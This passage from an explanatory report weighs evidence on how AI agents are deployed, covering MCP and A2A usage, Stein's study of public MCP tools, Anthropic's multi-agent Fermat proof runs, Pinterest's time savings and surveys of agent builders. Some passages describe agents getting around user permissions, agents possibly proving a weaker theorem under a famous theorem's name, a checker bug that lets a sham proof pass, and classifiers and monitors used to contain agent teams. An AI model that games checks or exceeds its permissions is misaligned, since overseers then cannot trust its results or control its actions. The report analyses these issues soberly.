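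A2A has clearly reached the third of these levels, with production-ready kits in five programming languages and support on Google, Microsoft and AWS cloud platforms. For the top level, the Linux Foundation reports live deployments in supply chains, financial services, insurance and IT operations, but gives no number of agents, tasks or messages. The sceptical blog post has no usage data either. It argues from design that a company with one agent, or with several agents in one program, can use ordinary code instead and gains little from A2A. If that is right, A2A's potential market is much smaller than MCP's, and a low user count would not by itself mean the protocol had failed.

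### Stein's study of 177,436 tools

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) provides the most detailed independent evidence on what MCP servers are for. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, studied public MCP tools created between November 2024 and February 2026.

The search covered GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. On GitHub, Stein looked for projects that mentioned "mcp server" in their name, description, tags or introductory file and had at least one star, a user's mark of approval. Stein also checked two well-known lists of servers to make sure no prominent ones were missing. The search produced 73,338 candidates. Stein then removed duplicates and projects without stars, and used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 model to remove documentation and unrelated code. Servers also had to describe their tools clearly.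 About a quarter of the candidates remained, 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools. Such a large drop is a reason to be careful with raw registry totals such as the 78,140 above.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also classified each tool as a perception tool, which reads data; a reasoning tool, which analyses it; or an action tool. It assigned each tool to one of 12 broad kinds of work, based on the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupational tasks. It also labelled each server by whether it gave access to a narrow environment, such as one company's payment system, or an open one, such as the whole web.

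To check the labels, Stein had people with master's degrees or doctorates in machine learning classify samples of 100 items without seeing the model's answers.

| Classification | Raters' agreement with the model | Agreement among raters (Fleiss' kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Perception, reasoning or action | 81% | 0.7 |
| Kind of work | 78% | 0.32 |
| Narrow or open environment | 72% | 0.3 |

Fleiss' kappa measures how much raters agree beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The raters mostly agreed on which tools take actions. They agreed much less on kinds of work and open environments, so the exact percentages for those deserve less confidence.

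Stein estimated use from monthly downloads on NPM and PyPI. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers, about a fifth, to a package there, and these had 78 million downloads in total. The registries count downloads of whole servers, so Stein treated each download as one use of every tool on the server. If an agent installs a file server and only reads files, `edit_file` still counts as used just as often as `read_file`. The study's "usage" is therefore closer to a measure of which tools agents had available than of which they used.

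Software and IT work accounted for 67% of published tools, and servers for such work received 90% of downloads. Business management, finance and customer service came second, with 18% of tools but only 5% of server downloads. Some of this imbalance arises because the data come from NPM and PyPI, which are for programmers. Stein also checked Smithery's usage records, which include servers hosted online, and found an IT share of 80%.

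Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among servers from registered companies, it rose more, from 21% to 71%. Most of the shift came from tools that control a web browser or a whole computer, such as Microsoft's Playwright server. Among published tools, however, 36% were action tools and about half only read data. Developers thus favoured a fairly small set of powerful action tools.

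The trend depends heavily on a few popular packages. On NPM, 13 servers received 79% of all downloads, and Stein acknowledges that misclassifying a handful of them would affect the results. The starting figure of 27% also comes from the month MCP was released, when there was little to install. Monthly downloads were still only about 80,000 in January 2025, compared with 14 million in February 2026. The direction of the change is credible, since browser control did become popular and the raters agreed well on what counts as an action, but its precise size is less certain.

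Stein also estimated how serious the actions could be, using a survey in which American workers rated the consequences of their decisions. Most action tools belonged to occupations in the middle of that scale, such as computer administration, but finance had many more than its high stakes would predict. The number of servers able to handle payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. In medicine, the public tools could process images but not authorise prescriptions. These results cover only public tools, and a bank or hospital is unlikely to publish the tools it builds for its own systems.

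AI programs wrote or helped write a growing share of the servers. Stein searched each project's history for traces such as an automatic co-author label or a settings file for a programming agent. Among new servers, the share with such traces in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Anthropic's Claude accounted for 69% of all servers with such traces.

This method misses anyone who copies code from a chat window. Stein also ran a commercial detector of AI-written text on the introductory files of 197 projects, and the search for traces had caught only 28% of the projects the detector flagged. The two methods measure different things, since a person can write the code and use a model to write the introduction, but the comparison supports Stein's view that 62% is an underestimate. Part of the rise over time could come from programming agents labelling their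 work more consistently, although that seems unlikely to explain a tenfold increase.

About half of the downloads came from the United States, around 20% from Western Europe and 5% from China. These figures are based on the internet addresses of computers that installed any of 528 servers from PyPI, whose users are mainly Western. If a German company runs its automated tests in an American data centre, its downloads would be counted as American.

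Stein acknowledges that the download data "might mostly indicate which tools are piloted most by developers" rather than which ones companies use in routine production. The data exclude private copies, stored installations and ready-made connectors in products such as Claude's chat app. They would also exclude the MCP servers built into DaVinci Resolve Studio, a video editor, and Cinema 4D, an animation program, in September 2026. Office staff and designers probably use MCP mostly through connectors and built-in servers, so the 90% figure for software work is likely too high for MCP as a whole.

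Installation counts will also become less informative as general-purpose tools become more popular. A browser tool can book a flight or file a tax return, and its installation count doesn't show which. Stein adds that this kind of monitoring will stop working altogether if agents start to write their own tools as they need them.

### Counts of queries and calls

A few companies have published figures for what agents did after installation. Honeycomb sells software that engineers use to find faults in running systems. In July 2026 its director of AI strategy, Austin Parker, reported that agents made nearly 20% of all monthly interactive queries. According to Honeycomb's documentation, agents can use the company's MCP server to search logs and traces, check the state of alerts and record an investigation, among other tasks.

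This is stronger evidence than any download count, because each query is an operation that an agent requested from a commercial product. But agents' share of queries can overstate their share of the investigating. If an engineer typically needs four queries to find a fault and an agent runs 20, agents could make 20% of the queries while handling only about 5% of the faults. Honeycomb's customers are also software engineers, and Stein found that most of the tools are for that group, so Honeycomb's figure is a poor guide to how much an accounts department uses agents.

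The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) collects three more figures, all from companies' posts on social media. In August 2026, ChatGPT users triggered 98 times as many MCP tool calls as in January. Resend, an email service for developers, passed one million MCP calls in a month. Daily MCP users at Railway, a cloud hosting company, grew by more than 500% between July and August, and many of their calls concerned deployments and logs.

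Only Resend's figure is an absolute number, and it works out at about 33,000 calls a day. Without January's total, the 98-fold rise doesn't show how many calls were made. OpenAI was also extending MCP support in ChatGPT during this period, so some of the growth came from users gaining access to more tools. Calls can also rise faster than requests. In the foundation's example, a user's request for help preparing for a meeting can require separate calls to a calendar, Slack, email and Google Drive.

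All four companies have an interest in reporting success, and companies whose agents go unused have little reason to publish anything. Unlike download counts, the figures still establish that some MCP servers handle regular work for paying customers, but they don't establish how common this is.

### A2A on Chinese phones

The best-documented use of A2A is on phones in China. Huawei has made the protocol the standard link between its assistant Celia and the agents inside apps. Celia can hand long tasks to an app's agent, ask it for recommendations, or operate the app's screens through it. Huawei supports these functions, but the foundation does not report how many apps offer them or how often people use them.

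Tencent's messaging app WeChat could be a larger test because it has 1.4 billion users. Li (2026) reported on 4 June in *Tencent Is Working to Let Phone AI Assistants Trigger WeChat Calls, Messages* that Tencent was working with Huawei, Xiaomi, Honor, Oppo and Vivo, and that some of them had finished connecting their assistants. Honor's assistant was the first to connect, and the others were following gradually, according to Caixin Global (2026). The assistants can message a named contact or start a voice or video call with them. A Tencent customer service representative told Li that the functions would improve gradually.

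Cheng's *WeChat opens the door to phone-based AI agents, on its own terms* describes how a phone's assistant can act within WeChat. The assistant interprets what the user wants and sends an instruction to WeChat's own agent, which carries it out in the background and returns the result. Both the user and WeChat have to authorise the action.

Phone makers had earlier built assistants that operated WeChat without its permission by reading the screen and simulating taps, for example to send someone money, and WeChat blocked them. In December 2025 ByteDance and ZTE previewed a phone whose assistant worked in a similar way across apps, and users soon reported that WeChat was logging them out. Agent-to-agent links let Tencent accept phone assistants while deciding what they may do. Tencent's choice is therefore evidence that the owner of a powerful app values this control. It is weaker evidence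 that A2A works better than the alternatives, since Tencent had blocked the main one.

The meaning of "A2A" in these reports is also somewhat unclear. Cheng and Li both use it as an abbreviation for agent-to-agent capabilities in general, and neither mentions Google's standard. The Agentic AI Foundation and a summary on Caixin Global's site do identify the link as the A2A protocol. The same doubt applies to JD.com, whose shopping agent reportedly takes requests from assistants on Huawei, Oppo and Honor phones through what TechNode (2026) calls "Agent-to-Agent (A2A) integration".

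Huawei's own engineers see problems with using the current protocols on phones. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Collaboration Context and AuthZ*, a short talk to the internet's main standards body, Li and Shao said that phones have tight limits on tokens, battery power and delay. They argued that when agents update each other in plain text, as under A2A and MCP, they use far more tokens and some tasks fail.

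## What companies report about gains in their own deployments

Call counts show that agents do regular work at some companies, but not whether the work pays. Most public evidence on that comes from the companies themselves, which report hours saved or jobs finished faster. Four checks help in reading such a figure:

- What did the company measure? Hours that staff logged are better evidence than hours that somebody estimated, and lines of code are weak evidence of any saving.
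- What did it compare the result with? The baseline might be people working alone, people using an older model, or one agent instead of many.
- Did it count the full cost, including the models, the checking and the repair of mistakes?
- Who chose the case? A company that picks one project out of hundreds will usually pick a good one.

Suppose the furniture retailer reports that its orchestrator settles an invoice dispute in 4 minutes, while a clerk takes 30. The apparent saving is 26 minutes. If a clerk spends 10 minutes checking each result, and one result in ten needs an hour of repair, the average saving falls to 26 − 10 − 6 = 10 minutes, not counting the cost of tokens. If the retailer timed only its simplest disputes, the saving on the others could be even smaller, or negative.

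### 1,000 agents and Fermat's Last Theorem

Anthropic has published a detailed account of an unusually large team of agents that had to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages. Formalising a proof means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step, and the agents did this in Lean, a programming language for this purpose. A proof for human readers skips steps that experts find obvious, but Lean needs all of them, and mathematicians expected the job to take years.

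Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof in September 2026, after dozens of its agents had worked on it from 7 to 17 August. In November, Martin (2026) reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that a team of 1,000 Anthropic agents had reproduced the result in 28.7 hours.

The agents in the September run used Prove2Me, a platform that Columbia University's DAPLab (2026) built for people and AI agents to formalise mathematics together. It stores a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on. An agent can split a hard statement into parts, and other agents can look up which parts are ready to prove. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem, then occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement. The agents wrote the intermediate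 statements, and usually checked that another agent's statement was true before any of them tried to prove it. This caught several false statements early.

For the November run, Anthropic dropped Prove2Me and built the harness from general-purpose tools. Each agent had its own small virtual machine with a command line, a file editor and Lean. Anthropic had first tried a single shared machine, but with about 100 agents it ran out of memory, disk space or processing power, and engineers had to stop or restart more than half of the 100-agent runs.

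One agent led 999 helpers. In the prompt, the lead was instructed to split the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers were instructed to expect work from the lead and ask if a task was unclear. All of them could read and write to a shared database, which they used to claim tasks, leave notes and log finished work. Anthropic chose a common type of database that Claude could already use and that could handle 1,000 agents writing at once. Agents submitted finished proofs to a shared code repository, where an automatic grader checked them. No researcher steered the team, though the harness sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining, each with encouragement to keep going.

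Anthropic combined several safety controls because it considered no single one enough to contain a team of agents. The virtual machines had no internet access and could reach the outside only through a gateway, which passed on requests to the model, the repository and the database. A classifier checked whether each command and file edit was safe before it ran. A separate monitor reviewed all the team's actions afterward, so it could detect problems but not block them.

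These controls suit a task that needs no outside contact. The furniture retailer could not cut its orchestrator off from the internet, because the orchestrator has to query the supplier's agent and send email. The retailer would have to rely more on the classifier and the monitor, which can miss things. Agents can also affect each other through the shared database, since a misleading note from one agent is available to the other 999.

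The two runs differed in much more than the number of agents:

| | September run | November run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Model | An internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | An early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Coordination | Prove2Me | A shared database and code repository |
| Human direction | Occasional instructions from a researcher | None during the run |
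| Starting material | The theorem's statement and existing public libraries | 60 statements to prove, their definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 proved lemmas from the September run |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lean code | 13 million lines | About 1.9 million lines |

The starting material may matter most. The November team began with a workable division of the problem, because the 60 statements were the theorem itself and 59 milestones on the way to it, whereas the agents in the September run had to find a division themselves. The November team also did not have to re-prove the 47 lemmas (smaller results that a proof builds on).

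Token counts help separate the possible causes. Eleven days is 264 hours, so the November run was about nine times as fast. The September agents produced about 23 million output tokens an hour and the November agents about 70 million. The November team therefore needed about a third as many tokens and produced them about three times as fast, which together account for the ninefold gain. A larger team can explain the faster production, with some help from the model, since Anthropic says Fable 5.2 is up to 30% faster than its predecessor. Adding agents would not obviously reduce the total number of tokens, so the better model, the milestones and the lemmas are more likely reasons for that reduction.

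The team was also probably more than ten times as large but produced only three times as many tokens an hour, so output per agent must have fallen sharply. Many of the helpers may have spent much of the run waiting for Lean to check their work or for something useful to do.

Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, gives list prices of $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5.1 and $40 for Fable 5.2. At those prices, the output tokens would cost about $300,000 for the September run and $80,000 for the November run. These rough estimates exclude the virtual machines and the engineers' time. They also exclude input tokens, which could add a great deal because an agent rereads earlier material on every pass through its loop.

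On the first of the four checks, the result is very strong because Lean verified it. The baseline is much weaker. To find out what the extra agents contributed, Anthropic would have to give the same model and starting material to a team of, say, 50 agents. The company also chose the case and sells the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the launch announcement from the same day, lists the achievement as "formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours", which leaves out the milestones and lemmas. Martin is more careful and calls the run a "toy experiment".

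Comparisons with human work also need care. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who started a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in 2024, called the September result an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement". But The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* also reports that the mathematician with a five-year grant for this work thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. The agents translated a known argument rather than discovering a new one. Anthropic adds that the proof is not yet in a form that could be added to Mathlib, Lean's main community library, so mathematicians have more work to do before they can maintain and reuse it there.

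### Why automatic checking suits a large team

Adding agents usually creates more output for somebody to check. Lean removes most of that work because it can check the whole November proof without anyone reading it. A person reading one line every five seconds, eight hours a day, would need more than 300 working days to get through the proof once.

Automatic checks also keep errors from compounding. If the agents had proved the 60 statements without a checker, and each proof had an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 60 were right would have been 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. Lean rejects a faulty proof before other agents build on it, so fixing it takes only the tokens for another attempt.

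Proofs are also easy to divide. An agent that uses a lemma needs only the lemma's statement, so another agent can work on the proof at the same time, or replace it later, without disrupting other agents' work. Prove2Me therefore stored each statement and its proof in a separate file that Lean could process independently.

However, Lean does not check whether a statement means what people intended, so an agent could prove a weaker theorem and give it a famous theorem's name. For the September proof, Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that the final statement matched Mathlib's statement of the theorem.

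Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed that a bug in the proof checker Lean, in stable versions up to 4.33.1, let a sham proof of the theorem pass. A team of agents that makes thousands of attempts could find such a bug by chance, and a company that relies on one automatic check would not notice. The finding does not undermine Anthropic's proof, which two independent external checkers also examined.

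The results of software work are easier to check than those of other ordinary business tasks. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by the Anthropic researcher Carlini, describes 16 agents that wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. After nearly 2,000 sessions, they had a 100,000-line compiler that could build the core of the Linux operating system for three types of processor. Using the model cost $20,000, or about $10 a session and 20 cents a line.

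Carlini reported the cost, $20,000, which makes this case more useful than most, but the figure excludes the researcher's own time. Building Linux is also a demanding test, but passing it does not show that the compiled programs run fast or that an engineer could maintain the compiler. Carlini chose the project as a stress test, so its cost is a poor guide to what a company would pay for software it needed.

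Many office tasks have no such test. No program can determine whether the furniture retailer should give up the disputed $600, because that depends on whose count to believe and how much the retailer values the supplier. Assigning a thousand agents to invoice 4471 would therefore mostly produce more opinions for the clerk to read.

### Anthropic's research system of June 2025

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) described the system behind Claude's research feature. A lead agent running Claude Opus 4 planned the search, and subagents running the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 looked for information in parallel. On an internal test, this system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. Anthropic's example of a suitable question was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. Subagents could research different companies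 at the same time, whereas a single agent searched for them one after another and failed to find the answer.

Anthropic reported that its agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. In its analysis of results on BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. The 90.2% gain may therefore come largely from using more tokens, and a single agent using the same number of tokens might have achieved part of that gain. Independent experiments have since made this comparison more directly.

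The percentage is also relative. A rise from 20 to 38 points on a test is a 90% improvement, and so is a rise from 50 to 95, but only a system that scores 95 would be reliable enough to use without much checking. Anthropic also wrote the test and built both of the systems it compared.

In 2025 Anthropic considered most programming a poor fit for such teams, because it has fewer parts that agents can work on in parallel and because models were not yet good at coordinating. The November 2026 run shows that this limit now applies less, at least to formal proofs, which are easier to divide than most software.

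### Pinterest's 7,000 hours a month

Pinterest, the image-sharing company, has published one of the few figures for time saved through MCP. Wang, a software engineer there, describes how in a year the company went from finding MCP interesting to running a collection of MCP servers, with a central registry and connections to its programming tools and internal chat. sysdesign-wiki's *Building an MCP Ecosystem at Pinterest* (2026) quotes a passage in which Pinterest reported 66,000 calls a month from 844 monthly users, and savings "on the order of 7,000 hours per month". The passage gives the date as January 2025, which is probably a mistake for January 2026, since Anthropic had released MCP only two months before the earlier date.

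Simple division makes the figure easier to judge:

- 7,000 hours ÷ 844 users = 8.3 hours per user per month
- 7,000 hours ÷ 66,000 calls = 6.4 minutes per call
- 66,000 calls ÷ 844 users = 78 calls per user per month

Pinterest estimated the 8.3 hours saved instead of logging them. The figure is about 5% of a 160-hour working month, which is believable for engineers who search logs and databases all day. Pinterest's software counts the calls to each tool automatically, and the tool's owner estimates how many minutes one call saves. Briefly's *Pinterest Deploys Production-Scale Model Context Protocol Ecosystem for AI Agent Workflows* says the owners base their estimates on "lightweight user feedback" and a comparison with doing the work by hand. Pinterest then multiplies calls by minutes and adds up the results.

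The total therefore depends heavily on the estimates. If each call actually saved 3 minutes on average, the total would be 3,300 hours. Tool owners also have some reason to estimate high, since Pinterest treats time saved as its main measure of success.

Multiplying the minutes saved per call by the number of calls can also overstate the savings, because an agent may make several calls to answer one question. Suppose an engineer could find the cause of a failed job by hand in 10 minutes, and an agent makes five calls to find it. At 6.4 minutes a call, the method counts 32 minutes saved. It would also count calls made by mistake, unless the owner had allowed for them in the estimate.

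Comparisons with manual work can also overstate the time saved. In a study of OpenAI's public Codex repository, the research group Epoch AI asked language models to estimate how long the contributions of 41 engineers would have taken without AI. By these estimates, on 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, the engineers produced more than 24 hours' worth of unassisted work, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats such estimates only as an upper bound on time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different. Similarly, a Pinterest engineer who can query a database through an agent may ask questions that they would not have spent 10 minutes answering manually, so counting 10 minutes saved for each answer would be too high, even if the answers are useful.

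Estimates of effort can also be badly wrong even when they come from whoever is doing the work. On the morning of the fifth day of the September Fermat run, the agents estimated in their shared plan that the rest of one major part would take "1–3 weeks". They finished it at about 9:40 that evening. Logging hours does not fully solve the problem. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found its own time measurements unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once.

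Pinterest's 7,000 hours are also a gross figure. A net figure would subtract spending on the models, the work of engineers who build and maintain the servers, and the time people spend checking results, including confirming dangerous actions when Pinterest's agents ask them to. The call and user counts are solid evidence that several hundred people at Pinterest find the tools worth using. The hours are better treated as a rough estimate of the benefit, probably on the high side.

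### Figures from Google, Uber and Rakuten

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has reported that agents and developers together completed a complex code migration (converting existing software to a new system) six times faster than a year earlier. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports this figure and a rise in the share of new code that AI generates and developers then review, from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% at the time of the article.

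Time to completion is a better measure than a share of code. The baseline is less clear, because migrations differ in size and Google's developers already used AI heavily a year earlier. If the jobs were similar, the sixfold gain reflects a year's combined improvement in models, tools and experience. The comparison also leaves out costs, since a migration that took six weeks instead of 36 could still have used more staff and computing each week.

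Migrations suit agents well for some of the same reasons that formal proofs do. Developers can often split them by file, and they can use existing tests to check whether the converted program behaves as before. A company is unlikely to see the same gain when it is designing a new product and has no working version to compare with.

Uber's figures are larger, but they measure use rather than gains. The Agentic AI Foundation's *How Uber Runs 60,000 AI Agent Tasks Per Week With MCP* reports 60,000 agent runs a week, more than 1,500 agents active each month, and AI use among over 90% of the company's 5,000-plus engineers. If engineers started all the runs, that would be about 12 each per week. The count doesn't distinguish between a run that fixed a serious fault and one whose result an engineer threw away. The figures do show that MCP can serve a company with more than 10,000 internal services.

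Customer stories on vendors' websites are weaker evidence. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* features Yusuke Kaji, general manager of AI for business at the Japanese company Rakuten, who has tested Claude models since September 2024. Over nearly a dozen model releases, Kaji has seen the amount of work he can hand to an agent grow. His opinion is informed by comparing many models on real work. But Anthropic selected the customer and published the story, and it would be unlikely to feature a customer whose agents had disappointed.

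### Failed attempts and scaled-back deployments

Companies seldom publish the projects they abandon, but some failures appear in accounts of successes. Before the September Fermat run, several of Anthropic's attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The 11 days begin with the launch on Prove2Me, so they exclude these attempts, as the 6-billion-token figure apparently does too. The failed attempts still supplied about 7% of the final proof's lines, not counting automatically generated ones, or roughly 700,000 lines.

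A company that copied Anthropic's final design might avoid those failures, but one with a new kind of task would have to develop its own, and its first attempts might fail too.

Klarna, the Swedish payments company, partly reversed its shift to AI customer service. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service staff and resolving queries in under 2 minutes, down from 11. In May 2025 Bloomberg reported that Klarna was recruiting people for customer service again. The chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality. Klarna kept the assistant and made it easier for customers to reach a person.

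Klarna's 2024 figures covered the assistant's first month and included a customer satisfaction score on par with that of human staff. So even a company that measures quality can get an early result that does not last, or an average that does not show poor service for customers with difficult problems. Most cases from other companies also describe a single project or month.

### When faster coding does not mean faster research

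Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, even though AI laboratories should be among the first companies to benefit from agents, since they have the newest models and employ people who know how to use them. The report, which covers a model developed by Google DeepMind, also found that AI had automated some parts of the work while people remained involved. Yet AI generates three-quarters of Google's new code by the company's own count, The Decoder reported.

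A standard formula, known as Amdahl's law, helps to explain how AI can write most of the code without speeding up the research much. If a fraction f of a project's time goes on work that becomes s times faster, the whole project speeds up by

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s).

If coding takes up 30% of a research project's time and agents make the coding six times as fast, the whole project becomes 1 ÷ (0.7 + 0.05), or about 1.33, times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project could not be more than about 1.43 times as fast. The gain would be smaller if researchers had to spend longer reviewing code, and it could disappear if they were mainly waiting for computers to finish training runs.

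Google's finding also carries some weight because it runs against the company's interest in promoting its products. But the incentives are mixed, because the finding appears in a safety report, where evidence that AI was speeding up its own development would have counted as a risk.

In an interview the next month, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, instead described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Here, the term means that AI systems help scientists design, train, debug and improve the next systems. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), which covers the interview, also links this to a faster release schedule.

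Both accounts could be true. AI could have become important to progress while only maintaining its earlier pace, for example if each improvement had become harder to find. More frequent releases can also come from faster testing and packaging, without the models improving any faster. The safety report is the better evidence on the speed of research and development because it addressed the whole process. Kavukcuoglu's remark better indicates how much the laboratory now relies on AI.

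Anthropic shows stronger signs of acceleration. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that, according to Claude Code creator Boris Cherny, the amount of code written at the company had grown eightfold since the start of the year. Later in the year, METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's data on model performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

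If those estimates are right, an eightfold rise in code accompanied a roughly twofold rise in the pace of improvement, although the two figures cover different periods. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and the figure fell to 1.4 times when it included models from other laboratories. The estimates cover all kinds of AI assistance, so they do not isolate what teams of agents contributed.

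An assessment by an outsider with this much access is an improvement on a company's own announcement, but readers can check only part of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers.

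## What surveys and interviews with builders show

Companies choose which of their deployments to publicise. Researchers who run surveys and interviews can also reach companies that publish nothing and ask them all the same questions, but their findings still depend on what people say about their own work.

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues studied teams whose agents already had real users. From April to November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people who build agents. Most of the researchers worked at US universities, and others worked at IBM and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Google, Amazon, IBM, SAP and other companies that sell AI products or services supported the work with gifts.

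### Who answered

To find interviewees, the researchers started with contacts at large technology companies and then looked for teams in other industries and companies of other sizes. Fourteen of the 20 systems were in full production and six in pilots. Fifteen came from late-stage or mature organisations and five from younger startups.

The researchers advertised the survey at a Berkeley conference on agents, at an industry meet-up, through an online course and on social media. They received 306 valid responses, but only 111 respondents said what stage their system had reached. The main results cover the 86 systems that respondents said were in production or a pilot. A later version of *Measuring Agents in Production*, for the machine learning conference ICML, gives 86 as the size of the survey.

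All 47 questions were optional, so the number of answers behind each percentage varies:

| Finding about deployed systems | Share | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Builders wanted higher productivity | 80% | 66 |
| The agent runs at most ten steps before it needs user input | 68% | 60 |
| People check the agent's output | 74% | 31 |
| Builders compared the agent with a non-agent baseline | 39% | 31 |
| The system uses an outside framework | 61% | 29 |
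| The system combines several models | 59% | 22 |

The sample was not random, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it probably leans towards their own professional networks. They present the study as a record of leading practice, not of agents in general. Even in a random sample, 30 answers would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points in each direction.

### Fixed workflows and short runs

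Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams used fixed workflows. An insurance AI agent, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity, and then identifies risks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated copy of its systems with automated tests.

In 68% of the deployed systems surveyed, the agent could run at most ten steps before it needed user input, and in 47% at most four. Prototypes and research systems more often ran for tens of steps or had no limit. Interviewed teams said they restricted their agents to keep them reliable.

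However, an agent can stop for user input without anyone supervising it. A customer service agent that looks up an order, writes a reply and waits for the customer's next message has stopped for user input, although nobody at the company has checked its work. The 68% figure therefore shows that most runs were short, but it is weaker evidence of how many a responsible person reviewed.

The study also cannot show that fixed workflows made these systems succeed, because its main results leave out abandoned projects. If 80% of those projects also had fixed workflows, the design would have made no difference to a project's chances of success. *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (Su, 2026), an analysis of 234 conference talks by practitioners, has a similar limitation, because people whose agents failed have less reason to give a talk.

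### Why most interviewed teams wrote their own orchestration

Seventeen of the 20 interviewed teams had written their own orchestration code and called the models directly. Yet 61% of survey respondents with deployed systems used an outside framework, most often LangChain or LangGraph.

The teams that wrote their own code gave three reasons:

- They needed to connect agents closely to internal systems, which rigid frameworks made difficult. One company had to fit its agents into a different environment for each client.
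- The basic agent loop is short, and they preferred to write it themselves than to maintain a large library and everything it depends on.
- Some companies' security policies prohibit certain outside libraries.

Pan and colleagues suggest that teams move to their own code as their systems mature, and two of the interviewed teams had done so after building prototypes with frameworks such as CrewAI. But in the survey, framework use was almost as common among deployed systems as in the full sample, which included prototypes. If most teams dropped frameworks before production, it should be less common among deployed systems.

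More likely, the two methods reached different people. Most of the interviewed teams worked at established organisations, which can usually afford engineers to maintain custom code, while the survey also reached people through an online course and social media. The survey had only 29 answers on frameworks, so chance could also explain part of the gap.

Teams also had to manage several models at once. Some sent simple subtasks to cheaper models. Others kept an old model running beside its replacement, because their prompts and tests depended on the old model's behaviour and an upgrade could break the agent.

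### Benefits sought and comparisons made

Most builders wanted higher productivity (80%) and fewer hours of human work (72%), but only 12 of 31 respondents (39%) had compared their agent with existing software or with people doing the job. Another eight said that no alternative existed, and the rest had made no formal comparison. Of the 12 who had compared, 10 (83%) preferred the agent, though all of them were builders of agents.

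Several interviewed teams said that an agent that took minutes was still ten times as fast as a person. Part of this advantage came from shorter waits, because short-staffed teams could not start on every request at once. If an invoice at the furniture retailer waits 16 hours before a clerk spends 30 minutes on it, an orchestrator that finishes it within 4 minutes of its arrival cuts the turnaround from 990 minutes to 4 but saves the clerk at most 30 minutes of work.

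The teams considered the cost of running models negligible compared with the pay of the experts who would otherwise do the work, such as doctors and senior engineers. The same cost would be larger relative to a clerk's pay.

### How builders check their agents

Human review was the most common way to check output, used in 74% of deployed systems, followed by a second model that grades the output (52%) and automatic rules (42%). Respondents could choose more than one. Every interviewed team that used a model as a grader combined it with human review. In two cases, the grader sent answers with low confidence scores to an expert, and people checked a random sample of those with high scores.

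Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark (a set of test tasks with known correct answers). Programming agents can run existing software tests, but a mistake by an AI agent handling insurance may go unnoticed until the insurer loses money or a patient's approval is late.

Besides checking agents' work, many teams limited the damage an agent could do. Six gave their agents read-only access, so an agent could diagnose a fault but an engineer had to fix it. Three ran agents in isolated or simulated environments. One team gave each agent the same permissions as its user, but found that agents could get around these when tools or documents had conflicting settings. The study records that people check agents' work but does not report how many errors they catch.

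Startups had similar difficulties with testing. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 AI product companies linked to one startup accelerator in December 2025 and January 2026. Only three had structured test data with automatic evaluation, seven had no explicit criteria, and 16 reported unstable or inconsistent output.

### Did the pattern hold in 2026?

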